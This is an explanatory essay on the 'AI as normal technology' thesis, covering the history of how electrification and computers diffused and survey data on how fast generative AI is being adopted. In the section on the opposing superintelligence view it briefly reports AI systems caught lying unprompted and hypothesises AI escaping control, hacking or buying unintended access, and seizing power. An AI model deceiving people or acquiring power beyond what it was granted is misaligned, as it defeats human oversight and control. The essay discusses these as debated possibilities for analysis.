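# AI as a normal technology: slow diffusion and institutional adaptation

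## What "normal technology" means and what it denies

"AI as normal technology" is the view that artificial intelligence will change the economy and society about as much as electricity or the internet did, and that the change will likewise take decades. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), computer scientists at Princeton, set it out in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published that April by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They expect slow change because AI affects people's lives through use, and people take a long time to put a new technology to use. They conclude that people can keep AI under control with methods they already apply to other technologies, such as regulation, audits and security engineering, and that governments don't need drastic measures.

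The essay came out two weeks after *AI 2027*, a scenario of imminent superintelligence, and commentators have paired the two ever since. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. Readers who know their earlier book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), about AI products that do not work as advertised, could easily mistake the essay for more scepticism about what AI can do.

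Narayanan and Kapoor present the statement "AI is normal technology" as a description, a prediction and a prescription. The description is that present AI is a tool, and that comparing it with a human mind explains little about its effects. The prediction covers the foreseeable future. It is their median outcome, and they attach no probabilities to it; later in the essay they argue that numerical estimates of AI risk are personal judgments without grounding. The prescription is that policymakers should build resilience (a society's capacity to absorb harm, adapt and recover) and reject limits on who may obtain powerful AI.

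Someone might accept one of the three without the others, such as the description of AI in 2025 without the forecast. But the forecast depends partly on whether people follow the advice. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), a restatement by the same two authors, describes the view as much as a prescription as a prediction, because human choices could still produce radically different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*. This makes the view hard to test, because a bad outcome might mean that the forecast was wrong, or only that governments ignored the advice.

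### From a model to a changed profession

Much of the argument depends on separating four things that people often group together as "AI progress". Paul Ohm (2026), a legal scholar who reviewed the essay in *The New "Normal"*, explains the differences with an example from law.

Invention is the development of new AI methods and models that raise capability, as when a company trains a new large language model. Innovation is the development of products and applications, such as a legal research tool that another company builds on the model. Adoption happens when a law firm buys the tool and its lawyers start to use it. Diffusion is the social process by which adoption spreads from firm to firm and deepens inside each one, until the profession changes. Partners then staff cases differently, law schools teach other skills, and courts write rules on who is responsible for an AI system's mistakes.

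Different obstacles slow each step. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, reportedly scored in the top tenth of test takers on the bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor think this reveals remarkably little about its ability to practice law. The exam rewards recall of subject matter, which language models are very good at. A developer can check whether a tool sorts requests by area of law correctly, because there are right answers. Preparing a filing is harder to score because it takes judgment, and good lawyers disagree about strategy. Automating this sort of work would change the profession most, so it is hard to forecast AI's effect on law from test results.

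Even full diffusion of AI may bring smaller benefits than expected. According to the September guide, competition in legal services is so strong that productivity gains feed an arms race and add little value for society. For example, if two opposing firms can each draft motions twice as fast, they may file twice as many.

The stages also form a loop, as when lawyers find out where a tool fails, the vendor rebuilds it, and more lawyers take it up. Such loops ran for several decades with earlier general-purpose technologies (those that are used across most of the economy, improve over time, and prompt further inventions in the sectors that use them). Diffusion depends on what people do with a technology and how often, so a company that puts a chatbot on a billion phones overnight has only made it available. The end of the process may also look different from the beginning. In slides for a World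 Bank conference, Narayanan traces the sequence for software from language models to an AI code editor, then to individuals who make simple apps, and finally to "extreme personalization", which presumably means that people have software made for them alone.

### The view it opposes

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote against what they call the superintelligence view, which holds that AI may become so capable that it suddenly gains decisive power or escapes human control. Its holders would argue roughly that AI can learn to do AI research, and that once it does this well, each generation of systems will help build a better one and progress will speed up. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expects this loop of recursive self-improvement to start within two to ten years, as Scott Alexander writes in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. The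 loop would end in systems so capable that arguments about what AI cannot possibly do would no longer matter.

A system like that might acquire power that no one intended to give it, and if its goals differed from those of its makers, people might not get a second chance. Holders of the view already see warning signs. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, told the New York Times that people are catching AI systems lying when they were neither instructed nor trained to (quoted in Prospect, 2025). On this view, safety depends on giving the system the right goals, which is the aim of alignment research, before it becomes too powerful to correct. It would also help if only a few actors could build such systems, because governments could then monitor them.

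Alexander expects much faster progress than Narayanan and Kapoor do, but he calls the biggest disagreement "paradigmatic", and the September guide supports that description. In it, Narayanan and Kapoor tell readers disappointed with OpenAI's GPT-5 not to count their disappointment as evidence for the normal technology view. They add that a breakthrough tomorrow should not count as evidence against it either. They deny that rising capability leads to sudden effects, however fast capability rises.

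### Seven premises

Narayanan and Kapoor set out to state a worldview and do not number their premises, but their case divides into seven claims that can be true or false separately.

1. AI's effects come from its deployment and not from its development. A model that sits unused on a developer's servers neither cures nor dismisses anyone. The premise would fail if a system did serious damage while its developer was still training or testing it, before anyone had decided to deploy it.

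2. General-purpose technologies take decades to deploy. Electricity, for one, did little for factory productivity until owners redesigned their factories. If firms reorganized themselves around AI within a few years, or if AI took over the work of reorganizing them, history would be a poor guide.

3. Consequential tasks, in which errors are costly or dangerous, take longest. A chess program can lose millions of games while it learns, and no developer can let a car learn that way. A counterexample would be hospitals or courts that handed important decisions to new AI systems before those systems had any track record.

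4. Faster AI research does not remove these limits. Drug trials take time, and much of what a firm knows is written down nowhere, so a better algorithm does not dispose of either obstacle. This would be false if AI could learn from simulations or old records what now requires experiments on people and organizations. In a footnote to the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. That sits uneasily with the claim that the limits hold at any speed of research.

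5. Capability does not by itself give power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, because power also takes access, resources and authority. A system that could talk, buy or hack its way to access that nobody meant to grant would refute this.

6. Ordinary downstream defenses, placed where harm would occur, can therefore manage the risks. An email filter can stop a phishing message whether a person or a model wrote it. The "therefore" works better for a misbehaving AI system, which would have to obtain power first, than for a human attacker, who brings access and intent of his own and needs only the capability. The premise fails if AI helps attackers in some field faster than any filter, patch or screening program can catch up, and the damage is catastrophic.

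7. Institutions have the time and the freedom to act. Here Narayanan and Kapoor reject technological determinism, the idea that a technology sets its own course. They would be wrong if competition left companies and governments no real choice, or if institutions let the available years go by. Narayanan concedes, in an interview with Yascha Mounk for *Persuasion* (2026), that policymakers took well over a decade to wake up to the effects of social media.

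The conclusion that economic change will be slow depends on the premises about deployment, past technologies, costly errors and the speed of research. The conclusion that humans will remain in control also depends on the premises about power, defenses and institutions. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a reader can coherently hold one conclusion without the other, as the journalist Derek Thompson does. Thompson discussed the essay in May 2026 in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), he thinks the economy so far looks as it would under a normal general-purpose technology, but that the dangers in cybersecurity and biology justify extraordinary measures, including restrictions on what companies can release. His position is reasonable because slow diffusion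 does not protect anyone from a harm that a single early user can cause.

### Objections to the word "normal"

Mounk agreed with Narayanan that the change would take decades but objected to the name, saying that something on the scale of electricity feels "pretty abnormal". He has a point, because the title doesn't suggest how large a change Narayanan and Kapoor predict. They expect more and more human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and supervising them, and they compare this to the near-total redefinition of work in the Industrial Revolution. Narayanan replied that ordinary policy tools can work if the change takes decades. If AI transformed the economy in a year or two, he said, helping people learn new skills would be hopeless, and governments could only prepare for mass joblessness.

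*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a long rebuttal on Substack, grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually, at least at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. It argues that slow adoption is a fact about institutions rather than the technology they adopt. It also argues that earlier technologies complemented human thought whereas AI emulates it, so the change could be slow and still differ in kind.

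This objection is logically sound, but how much it weakens the essay depends on whether the difference in kind would change what people can do in response. On that question, Narayanan and Kapoor assume that established patterns of diffusion apply to AI unless specific evidence shows otherwise. Ohm likes the label because he thinks it places the burden of proof on those who say that AI will be unlike every earlier technology. That burden only determines who has to make their case first, and is not evidence about AI. Ohm also expects some "constructive misinterpretation" of the word "normal", and welcomes a slogan broad enough to include people who disagree with parts of the argument. He is one of them, since he would put less weight on resilience and more on the power of a few technology companies.

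Audrey Watters, a critic of education technology, objects from the opposite side. In a November 2026 talk, *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, she argues that calling AI "normal" presents it as the latest in a long line of mundane technologies, and so as part of a progress that nobody can refuse. She draws on the historian David Noble, who described how corporate and military interests shaped automation in post-war America, and she wants people to examine AI as a matter of power. She also asks what changed between "snake oil" and "normal". She thinks AI still doesn't work as advertised, and suggests that society may merely have grown used to the deception.

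Watters concedes that her reading may be ungenerous, and in one respect it is, because Narayanan and Kapoor also reject inevitability. They hold that if AI is normal technology, then inequality, mass surveillance and the concentration of power matter far more than the catastrophic risks. Still, she isn't alone in taking "normal" to mean "mundane". Four days before her talk, Lee Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, described people's adoption of generative AI as normal to the point of being boring.

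Narayanan and Kapoor had tried to prevent such readings a year earlier. In the September guide, they wrote that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. The spread of AI companions had surprised most observers, and nobody could predict AI's social effects three to five years on. They said "AI as Technology" would ideally have been the title, but they kept "normal" to counter the habit of treating AI as an exception. They have no scheme for sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. They restate their core thesis as the claim that a long causal chain connects gains in capability to effects on society, and that people can intervene at many points along it. They call this a very weak claim that looks almost tautological to readers who already accept it.

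Little follows from the causal chain alone, because even a long series of steps can happen quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor also believe that controlling AI without alignment does not seem particularly hard, and that limiting who can obtain powerful AI would make the risks worse in the long run. These are strong claims, and they also require the premises about power, defenses and institutions to be true.

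"AI as Normal Technology" sketches a world with AI far more advanced than that of 2025, but Narayanan and Kapoor say they do not know what comes after it. They also leave out military AI. At the dawn of the Industrial Revolution, they argue, it would have been useful to think about what an industrial world would look like, but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. Their position is therefore compatible with the view that AI will eventually become something without precedent, but not with the expectation of a fast takeoff, a rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI within months or a few years. They reject fast takeoff largely because they think the limits outside the laboratory will hold however fast the research inside it goes, and so they see no need to look further ahead.

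## Why electricity, computers and the internet took decades to raise productivity

The evidence that AI will take decades to change the economy comes mostly from economic history. Narayanan and Kapoor rely most on the economic historian Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), which compared the disappointing early returns from computers with those from electricity almost a century earlier.

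Electricity and computers are both general-purpose technologies, a concept that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995) set out in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*. They define these technologies as widely used, steadily improving, and having "innovational complementarities", meaning that improvements in the technology make research more productive in the industries that use it. A better electric motor, for example, makes it worthwhile to design a new kind of lathe. Such complementarities let one technology raise productivity across a whole economy, and they may also explain why the gains come late, since the industries using the technology must first develop these new designs.

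### From line shafts to new factories

In a steam-powered factory of 1880, a single engine turned steel shafts that hung from the ceiling of every floor. Leather belts ran from the shafts to the machines, which therefore had to stand in rows underneath. All the shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how American manufacturers got rid of this system over about half a century.

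Factory owners at first used electric motors only to replace the steam engine. In the 1890s a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, put electric motors in its basement next to the old steam engines, and one motor drove 1,200 looms through shafts and pulleys. The mill could now draw cheap power from a dam upriver, but nothing changed on the factory floor.

During the 1890s some manufacturers began to use several motors, each turning a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 such motors. With this "group drive", a manager could shut down one department while the others kept working, and put machines for related jobs close together. A factory typically saved 20 to 25 percent of its coal, but fuel for power made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of production, so this hardly affected total costs.

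The big gains came from "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor. Without overhead shafts, owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, build lighter roofs, let in daylight, and run cranes the length of the building. F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported in 1901 that factories with electric drive often produced 20 or 30 percent more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. His figures came from manufacturers who reported to engineering societies, and these tended to be enthusiasts, so the typical gain was probably smaller. The new layouts also gave workers more autonomy, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, and required firms to hire and train differently.

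By 1904 most engineers expected unit drive to become standard for large tools, but it became the most common system only in the 1920s. It needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive. Toolmakers had to redesign their machines around the motor, and a 1928 textbook still described this as a trend. Electric utilities also had to grow. Manufacturers bought the electricity for 36 percent of their motor capacity in 1909 and for 57 percent in 1919. Few owners would scrap equipment that still worked, so they often adopted the new system only when they put up a new building. Devine mentions a shoe factory in Maine that turned its old line shafts with electric motors until 1962.

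Productivity followed a similar timetable. According to David and Wright (1999), in *Historical Reflections on the Future of the ICT Revolution*, total factor productivity (output relative to inputs of labor and capital) in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919. David found in his 1990 paper that the spread of motors on the factory floor could statistically account for about half of the acceleration. David and Wright reject a purely technological explanation.

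Electricity took almost four decades to raise productivity after Edison opened his first central power station in the early 1880s, and that period contains two delays. For roughly the first 20 years, few factories had electric motors. In 1899, motors provided less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machines, and only 3 percent of American homes had electric light. Over the next 20 years or so, manufacturers installed motors and slowly rebuilt their factories around them. Narayanan and Kapoor write that dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics" for the whole period, but dynamos were rare for the first half of it. Separating the two delays matters for AI, because it might escape the first and not the second.

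### Computers and the internet

The economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review* in July 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Output per hour in the United States grew 3.4 percent a year between 1948 and 1973, but 1.2 percent a year between 1979 and 1997, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology. Economists called the combination of rapid invention and slow growth the productivity paradox.

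One explanation reviewed in *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) is that computers were not everywhere in an economically meaningful sense, because they made up a small share of the capital stock. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that computers supplied 0.56 percent of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, 4.9 percent in 1985 and 13.8 percent in 1990. When Solow made his remark, computers had spread through the economy about as far as electricity had spread through factories around 1900.

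Another explanation is that the statistics miss many improvements in quality. David thinks this is partly right, but his calculations show that it cannot explain most of the slowdown. For example, the economy's shift towards services and other activities whose output is hard to measure accounts for less than 12 percent of it.

Computers were also less useful than they looked. Owning a personal computer could cost a business ten times the purchase price, because somebody had to install software, train staff and fix problems. David points out that in the 1980s general-purpose PCs replaced machines built for particular tasks, such as dedicated word processors. Staff produced better-looking documents, but their organizations worked much as before, like the factories that installed electric motors but kept the old shafts.

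After 1995, growth in output per hour rose to about 2.5 percent a year, a percentage point more than in the first half of the decade. Economists disagreed about why. Computer makers were producing much more powerful machines at falling prices, which raised measured productivity in their own industry. Banks, wholesalers and other firms bought a lot of this equipment, and workers with more equipment produce more per hour even if nobody has found a better way to organize the work. The upturn might also have been a delayed gain from reorganization, or a temporary boom. In January 2000 David called himself a cautious optimist and thought it was too early to tell. Growth slowed again in the mid-2000s. The episode only partly supports the electrification story, because some of the gain came from making computers, which required no change in how customers worked.

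Narayanan notes in his World Bank slides that most knowledge work now passes through the internet, which would have sounded crazy at the beginning, yet its effects on productivity were small and took a few decades to unfold. But the internet is not really an independent third case. It came into general use during the boom of the late 1990s and ran on computers that firms had already bought, so its effects are hard to separate from those of computers.

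### Two models of the delay

Economists often describe the spread of a technology with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears the ceiling. If s is the share of potential users who have adopted the technology by year t, and m is the year in which it reaches half of them, then

s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(t − m)))

The rate b determines how steep the curve is. The odds of adoption, s/(1 − s), grow by a factor of e^b every year. They are 1 to 9 at 10 percent adoption and 9 to 1 at 90 percent, an 81-fold increase. Since the natural logarithm of 81 is about 4.39, going from 10 to 90 percent takes about 4.39/b years.

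By Devine's figures, electric motors provided about 25 percent of the power for driving factory machinery in 1909 and 78 percent in 1929. The odds, meaning the electric share divided by the remaining share, rose from 0.33 to 3.55 in those 20 years. That gives a logistic growth rate of b = 0.118 per year, at which going from 10 to 90 percent takes 4.39/0.118, or about 37 years. A logistic curve through these two points compares with the record as follows.

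| Year | Electric share of factory power | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 0.5% | 3% |
| 1899 | under 5% | 9% |
| 1909 | 25% | 25% |
| 1919 | 53% | 52% |
| 1929 | 78% | 78% |

The curve nearly matches the 1919 figure but is too high for the early years, when electrification lagged before catching up. A curve fitted only to the first data points would have got the later ones wrong. For the whole transition to take five years, b would have to be 0.88, more than seven times the rate for factory motors.

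The logistic curve also doesn't measure how much each adopter uses a technology. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that technologies no longer follow a logistic path once the data include intensity of use. A tally of adopters would count a factory with one motor the same as a factory with a motor on every machine, although most of the productivity gain came from moving from the first arrangement to the second.

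The second model concerns productivity. A firm that adopts a new technology also has to spend time on training and new procedures. National accounts include the wages for this work but, as David explains, they do not count the resulting know-how as output. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson built a model on this omission and called the result the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips before it rises. In simplified form, with the number of workers and machines constant,

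measured growth ≈ true growth + (r × ΔU − ΔJ) / Y

Here Y is the previous year's measured output, J is the unmeasured investment in a year, U is the stock of know-how from earlier investment, and r is the yearly return on that stock. Δ means the change from the year before. Measured growth is too low while J is rising and too high later, when J falls and U yields returns.

If a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year and moves five of them to redesigning its procedures, its measured output falls 5 percent in the first year, from 100 units to 95. In the second year the five continue, and their earlier work yields a 20 percent return, or one unit, so output is 96. In the third year they go back to production, and the ten units of know-how they built up yield two units, so output rises 6.3 percent to 102. The firm's true productivity never changed. Measured output left out the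 know-how it produced in the first two years, and most of the third-year increase came from the five workers returning to their old jobs.

A dip in productivity is not evidence that a boom is coming. If the redesign in this model had been worthless, output in the first two years would have been 95 and 95 instead of 95 and 96, a difference few statisticians could detect. David warns that firms may spend resources on "blind alleys" during a transition. Direct evidence of the know-how is stronger evidence than a dip. He cites research in which computers appeared to earn firms implausibly high returns, but most of the excess disappeared once the researchers also counted training and reorganization. He also cites a finding that stock markets valued computer-intensive firms far above their tangible assets, though that research dates from the late 1990s, when investors valued technology very generously.

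### How far the history applies to AI

Triplett objected to David's analogy on the grounds that computers were getting cheaper much faster than electricity ever had, an objection that applies at least as strongly to AI. David disputed the figures. The price of electric power fell by only 1.3 percent a year between 1892 and 1902, but by 10 percent a year between 1912 and 1920, which was faster than one estimate of the fall in the price of computer services around 1990. His more important reply was that price does not determine the pace of adoption, since a factory owner with free electricity would still have needed new machines and a new building.

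He was more careful about prediction than some people who cite him. He thought the changes around a general-purpose technology typically take "decades, rather than years", but he denied that the history of the dynamo could show how fast computers would spread or guarantee that productivity would surge. The history is better evidence that reorganization causes delay than of how long the delay will last.

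*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. The lag varied widely between technologies and was shorter for newer ones. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, a later paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the work to 31 technologies, including more recent digital ones. It found an average lag of 41 years, again with a decline over time.

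These numbers measure how long a technology took to reach a country, and the average includes many poor countries that waited a long time. They do not mean that AI will need 40 years. Chatbots reached most of the world within months or a few years, so by this measure AI has already departed from the pattern.

Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that a technology can be available without being widely used. The data partly support them. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, Comin and Mestieri (2018) separate when a technology arrives in a country from how intensively the country then uses it, because the two can differ widely. In the World Intellectual Property Organization's sample, developing economies used technologies about half as intensively as advanced economies did. Even Spain had only about as many personal computers per person in 2002 as the United States had in 1989. But Comin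 and colleagues found that countries converged three times as fast in their use of technologies developed since 1925 as in their use of older ones. So use has been speeding up too, at least among countries that are catching up. This does not show whether the leading countries reorganize any faster than they used to.

Long lags also appear in the wider samples, which makes it less likely that the famous cases are famous because they were slow. But a subtler kind of selection remains. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's definition of a general-purpose technology requires that it prompt inventions in other industries, which takes time, so a technology that fitted straight into existing work might spread quickly and never qualify. Devine describes something close to this in the earlier switch from water power to steam, which required no comparable redesign of factories. Manufacturers switched mainly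 for direct savings and because steam was available in any place and season.

Firms might adopt AI as factories first adopted electric motors, without changing how they are organized, and use it to replace workers. If so, the comparison with electricity could be badly misleading. Electric motors did little for factories that weren't redesigned, because they saved on fuel, which was a tiny part of total cost, whereas wages are a very large part in most businesses. If AI systems can do whole existing jobs, firms could save a great deal before they redesign anything. If AI can do only some of the tasks in a job, firms will still have to reorganize the remaining work before they see large gains, as they did with electricity.

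AI can also use infrastructure that earlier technologies had to wait for. AI companies need new data centers, but their customers already have phones, computers, cloud accounts and the internet. According to David, the main technical parts of a universal electricity supply were in place only around 1902 or 1903, some two decades after the first power stations. Measured from 1903, the productivity surge took about 16 years to arrive, instead of nearly 40. This is a rough estimate from a single case, but it suggests that a forecast of AI's productivity delay based on electrification should be a good deal shorter than the usual figure.

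After 1903, most of the remaining work was rebuilding factories. The equivalent for AI is changing firms' procedures, which could take more or less time. Firms might do it sooner because it requires no construction. But David noted in 1990 that a firm's ways of collecting and handling information do not wear out as buildings and engines do. Factory owners eventually had to replace their old mills and could then design the new ones around electricity, but an office can keep its old procedures indefinitely.

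## How fast generative AI is being adopted

Office workers were quick to try generative AI, which creates text, images, audio or video in response to prompts, though their offices may be slow to change procedures. The best evidence comes from *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024), which reports the first nationally representative survey of its use by Americans at work and at home. In August 2024, less than two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, nearly 40 percent of working-age adults had used generative AI. By comparison, the internet had reached only 20 percent after two years, and the personal computer 20 percent after three (Harvard Gazette, 2024).

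The claim that AI is spreading twice as fast as the internet did comes from counting everyone who uses each technology, however little they use it. This limits how much doubt the claim casts on forecasts based on earlier technologies.

### How the survey works

The three economists added their questions to an online survey of people aged 18 to 64, which takes much of its wording from the government's monthly Current Population Survey. They collected more than 10,000 responses in August and November 2024. The respondents come from a commercial panel, not a random sample, so the economists weight the answers to match the population by age, education, occupation and other characteristics.

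Using an online panel probably biased the survey only slightly, although people who join such panels might be keener on technology than everyone else. In February 2024, the Pew Research Center, which sampled postal addresses and included people without internet access, found that 27 percent of adults under 65 had used ChatGPT. The figure in the online survey later that year was 29 percent.

In 1984, government interviewers asked workers whether they directly used a computer for their job, and Bick and colleagues asked almost the same question about generative AI. They also had to choose a start date for each technology, which they say they did partly by asking ChatGPT. They used 1981 for the PC, when IBM released its first one, 1995 for the internet, when the US government opened it to commercial traffic, and 2022 for generative AI. These dates are debatable. Three popular home computers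 went on sale in 1977, for example, and counting from then would make PC adoption look slower.

Early adoption at work was only slightly higher for generative AI than for the personal computer. About 27 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs two years after ChatGPT's release, and 25 percent used a computer for theirs three years after the IBM PC's release. Most of AI's lead came from use outside work, which was 34 percent for AI and 5 percent for the PC.

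Bick and colleagues later raised their 2024 estimates. They had first asked people whether they had heard of generative AI, and had skipped the remaining questions for anyone who said no. In August 2025 they randomly assigned some respondents to a version that began by asking about use. In that group, 88 percent had heard of generative AI, compared with 80 percent in the group that got the old version. Bick and colleagues suspect that some people had said they hadn't heard of it to finish the survey faster. The correction added five or six percentage points to reported use. The final version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, published in *Management Science* in 2026, therefore puts adult use in late 2024 at 45 percent and concludes that AI also spread faster than the PC at work. The lead at work is modest, with about a third of workers using generative AI after two years, compared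 with a quarter using PCs after three.

### From users to hours

Narayanan and Kapoor, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, give two reasons not to conclude that AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies. First, PCs were expensive, so people who bought one probably meant to use it, whereas anyone can try a chatbot for free. Second, most people who had tried generative AI used it infrequently. Bick and colleagues accept the point about cost and write that similar adoption rates at work do not necessarily mean similar benefits.

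To show how little a large number of users can amount to, Narayanan and Kapoor convert use into productivity:

gain in labor productivity ≈ share of work hours that AI assists × fraction of that time saved

In an early version of the survey, AI assisted 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. If AI saves a quarter of that time, productivity rises by 0.125 to 0.875 percent. At the upper end, the average worker uses AI for 84 minutes in a 40-hour week and saves 21 minutes.

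They add that AI may even have spread "much slower" than the PC, depending on how one measures adoption. This is possible, but we can't tell from the 1984 question, which didn't cover how long people used their computers.

Their range for AI is also out of date. Bick and colleagues revised their estimate of the share of work hours assisted by AI in late 2024 to between 1 and 5 percent, and then to between 1 and 7 percent in the published paper. With the published range, the same calculation gives a gain of 0.25 to 1.75 percent, twice the original estimate. This does not include any growth in use since 2024.

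Use has also grown since then. The table below combines the August 2026 survey results published in Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* with earlier results from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The earlier results come from the economists' series in the bank's database, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (2026), *Adoption Rate for Work* (2026) and *Time Savings* (2026), and the assisted hours come from The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* The earliest figures date from August 2024 or soon after.

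| Measure | Earliest figure | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 44.6% | 61.8% | 60.8% |
| Workers who use it for their job | 33.3% | 45.2% | 40.5% |
| Work hours that it assists | 4.1% | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| Work hours that it saves | 1.4% | 2.2% | 2.1% |

With the August 2026 figure of 5.3 percent, Narayanan and Kapoor's calculation gives a gain of about 1.3 percent (5.3 × 0.25). Workers estimate a larger saving, 2.1 percent of all hours. Part of the gap comes from an ambiguity in "a quarter". When AI cuts a task from four hours to three, the hour saved is a quarter of the old time but a third of the new time, and the survey measures the new time. Using a third instead of a quarter raises the gain to about 1.8 percent. The remaining gap is small, given that workers have to guess how long they would have needed without AI.

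A gain of 1.3 to 2.1 percent over almost four years is roughly half a percent a year at most. The estimate also assumes that people use the time they save for more work. The newest figures are well above Narayanan and Kapoor's range but still support their broader point that a majority of adults can use a technology while it changes total output very little.

### Is use still growing, and is it getting deeper?

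The share of workers who use AI for their jobs fell by almost five percentage points in the three months to August 2026, after rising for six quarters in a row. The drop is hard to explain. Each wave includes roughly 3,000 workers, and chance alone would rarely produce such a large change in a sample that size. Summer holidays probably don't explain it either, because there was no similar dip in August 2025, and in 2024 the August figure was higher than the November one.

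Gallup's polls found the opposite trend. According to TechRadar's *Is this the tipping point for AI at work?*, 28 percent of American employees used AI at least a few times a week in February 2026, and 13 percent used it daily. By August those shares had risen to 32 and 16 percent, Exame's *Quanto do seu dia já passa por IA?* (2026) reports. The two surveys ask different questions, but a real five-point fall in the share of users should have shown up at least partly in Gallup's results. The drop may be an anomaly in one survey wave, and the next few waves should show whether it was.

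Depth of use matters more to the argument about slow diffusion, since a technology that people only try out won't reorganize anything. Between mid-2024 and May 2026, the share of workers who had used AI for work in the previous week rose from 28.2 to 39.2 percent, an increase of 39 percent. Assisted hours rose by 54 percent, so hours per weekly user grew by only about a tenth, and most of the increase in hours came from new users.

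On these figures, the average weekly user spends about 16 percent of the working week with AI, or more than six hours, which is substantial. Estimates from computer logs are much lower. ActivTrak, which sells monitoring software, analyzed 443 million hours of work at 1,111 organizations. According to Exame, 57 percent of the AI users in ActivTrak's data spent less than 1 percent of their hours in AI tools, which is under 24 minutes in a 40-hour week. Both findings could be true if a minority of people use AI for much of the day and raise the average. People may also overestimate their use, and ActivTrak's customers may differ from other employers.

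For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed almost 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their occupations and asked which they performed and which AI regularly helped them complete. The researchers call AI use "widespread but shallow". In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least one worker in five uses AI. But fewer than 3 percent of tasks are done with AI by most of the people who perform them, and no task is done with AI by more than 70 percent.

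AI use varies widely by occupation. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a summary of the research on the website of the Washington think tank Equitable Growth, reports that about 87 percent of computer and information research scientists use AI at work, compared with 5 percent of animal caretakers. Among laundry and dry-cleaning workers, the share is 49 percent, roughly double what common predictions of their "exposure" to AI would suggest.

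However, a person's type of work is a poor guide to whether they use AI, because most occupations contain both users and non-users. Experience with generative AI is a better guide. Workers who have used it for at least six months use it for more of their tasks, and the economists think this is because learning to use it takes effort but later helps with other tasks. Keen users may have started earlier, though, so today's beginners won't necessarily come to use it for more tasks. If they do, use per worker will grow for years even if AI stops improving.

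### Firms adopt later than their employees

The Census Bureau asks companies, not individuals, whether they use AI, and gets much lower figures. It originally asked whether they used AI in "producing goods or services". The share of firms answering yes was 3.7 percent in late 2023. According to TechInformed, it had reached about 10 percent by November 2025, when the bureau changed the question to cover AI in any business function, such as marketing or accounting. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18 percent of firms said yes to the new question by the end of 2025.

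The jump from 10 to 18 percent mostly reflects the new wording, and the Census Bureau treats the answers as a new series. Growth within each series is more informative. Adoption rose by 68 percent in the year to September 2025 on the old question, and from 18 to 22 percent by July 2026 on the new one. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) also describes the latter increase.

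Around the end of 2025, about 41 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs, while only 18 percent of firms said they used AI. Both figures can be accurate because the firm survey gives a bakery with five employees the same weight as a bank with 50,000, and a fairly small share of firms can employ a large share of workers. Employees also bring in tools on their own, and their managers may not know. Bick and colleagues quote Aaron Levie, the founder of the cloud storage company Box, who saw office workers do this with his product in the early 2010s because they were frustrated with the software their employers provided.

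The firm figures are probably more relevant to the productivity argument. An employee can save time on their own by drafting emails with a chatbot, but only a firm can change how it divides up work.

Small differences in survey method can reverse a ranking. *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that surveys of workers show more AI use in the United States than in Europe, while surveys of firms show the reverse. However, a European Central Bank survey found that 44 percent of employed respondents in the eurozone used AI at work at least weekly in August (Hürriyet Daily News, *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses*), compared with 39 percent in the American survey in May.

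### User counts, revenue and chat logs

The largest figures in the debate over adoption come from the AI industry. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had more than 300 million weekly users worldwide by December 2024. That count includes people who used it only once in a week.

*New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI* (Wham, 2026) presents a survey from a technology trade association. In November 2026, 75 percent of American adults had used generative AI at some point, up from 45 percent two years earlier, and 30 percent used it every day. The share who have ever used it can hardly fall, because it includes people who tried AI and gave it up, so daily use is a better sign that AI has become a habit.

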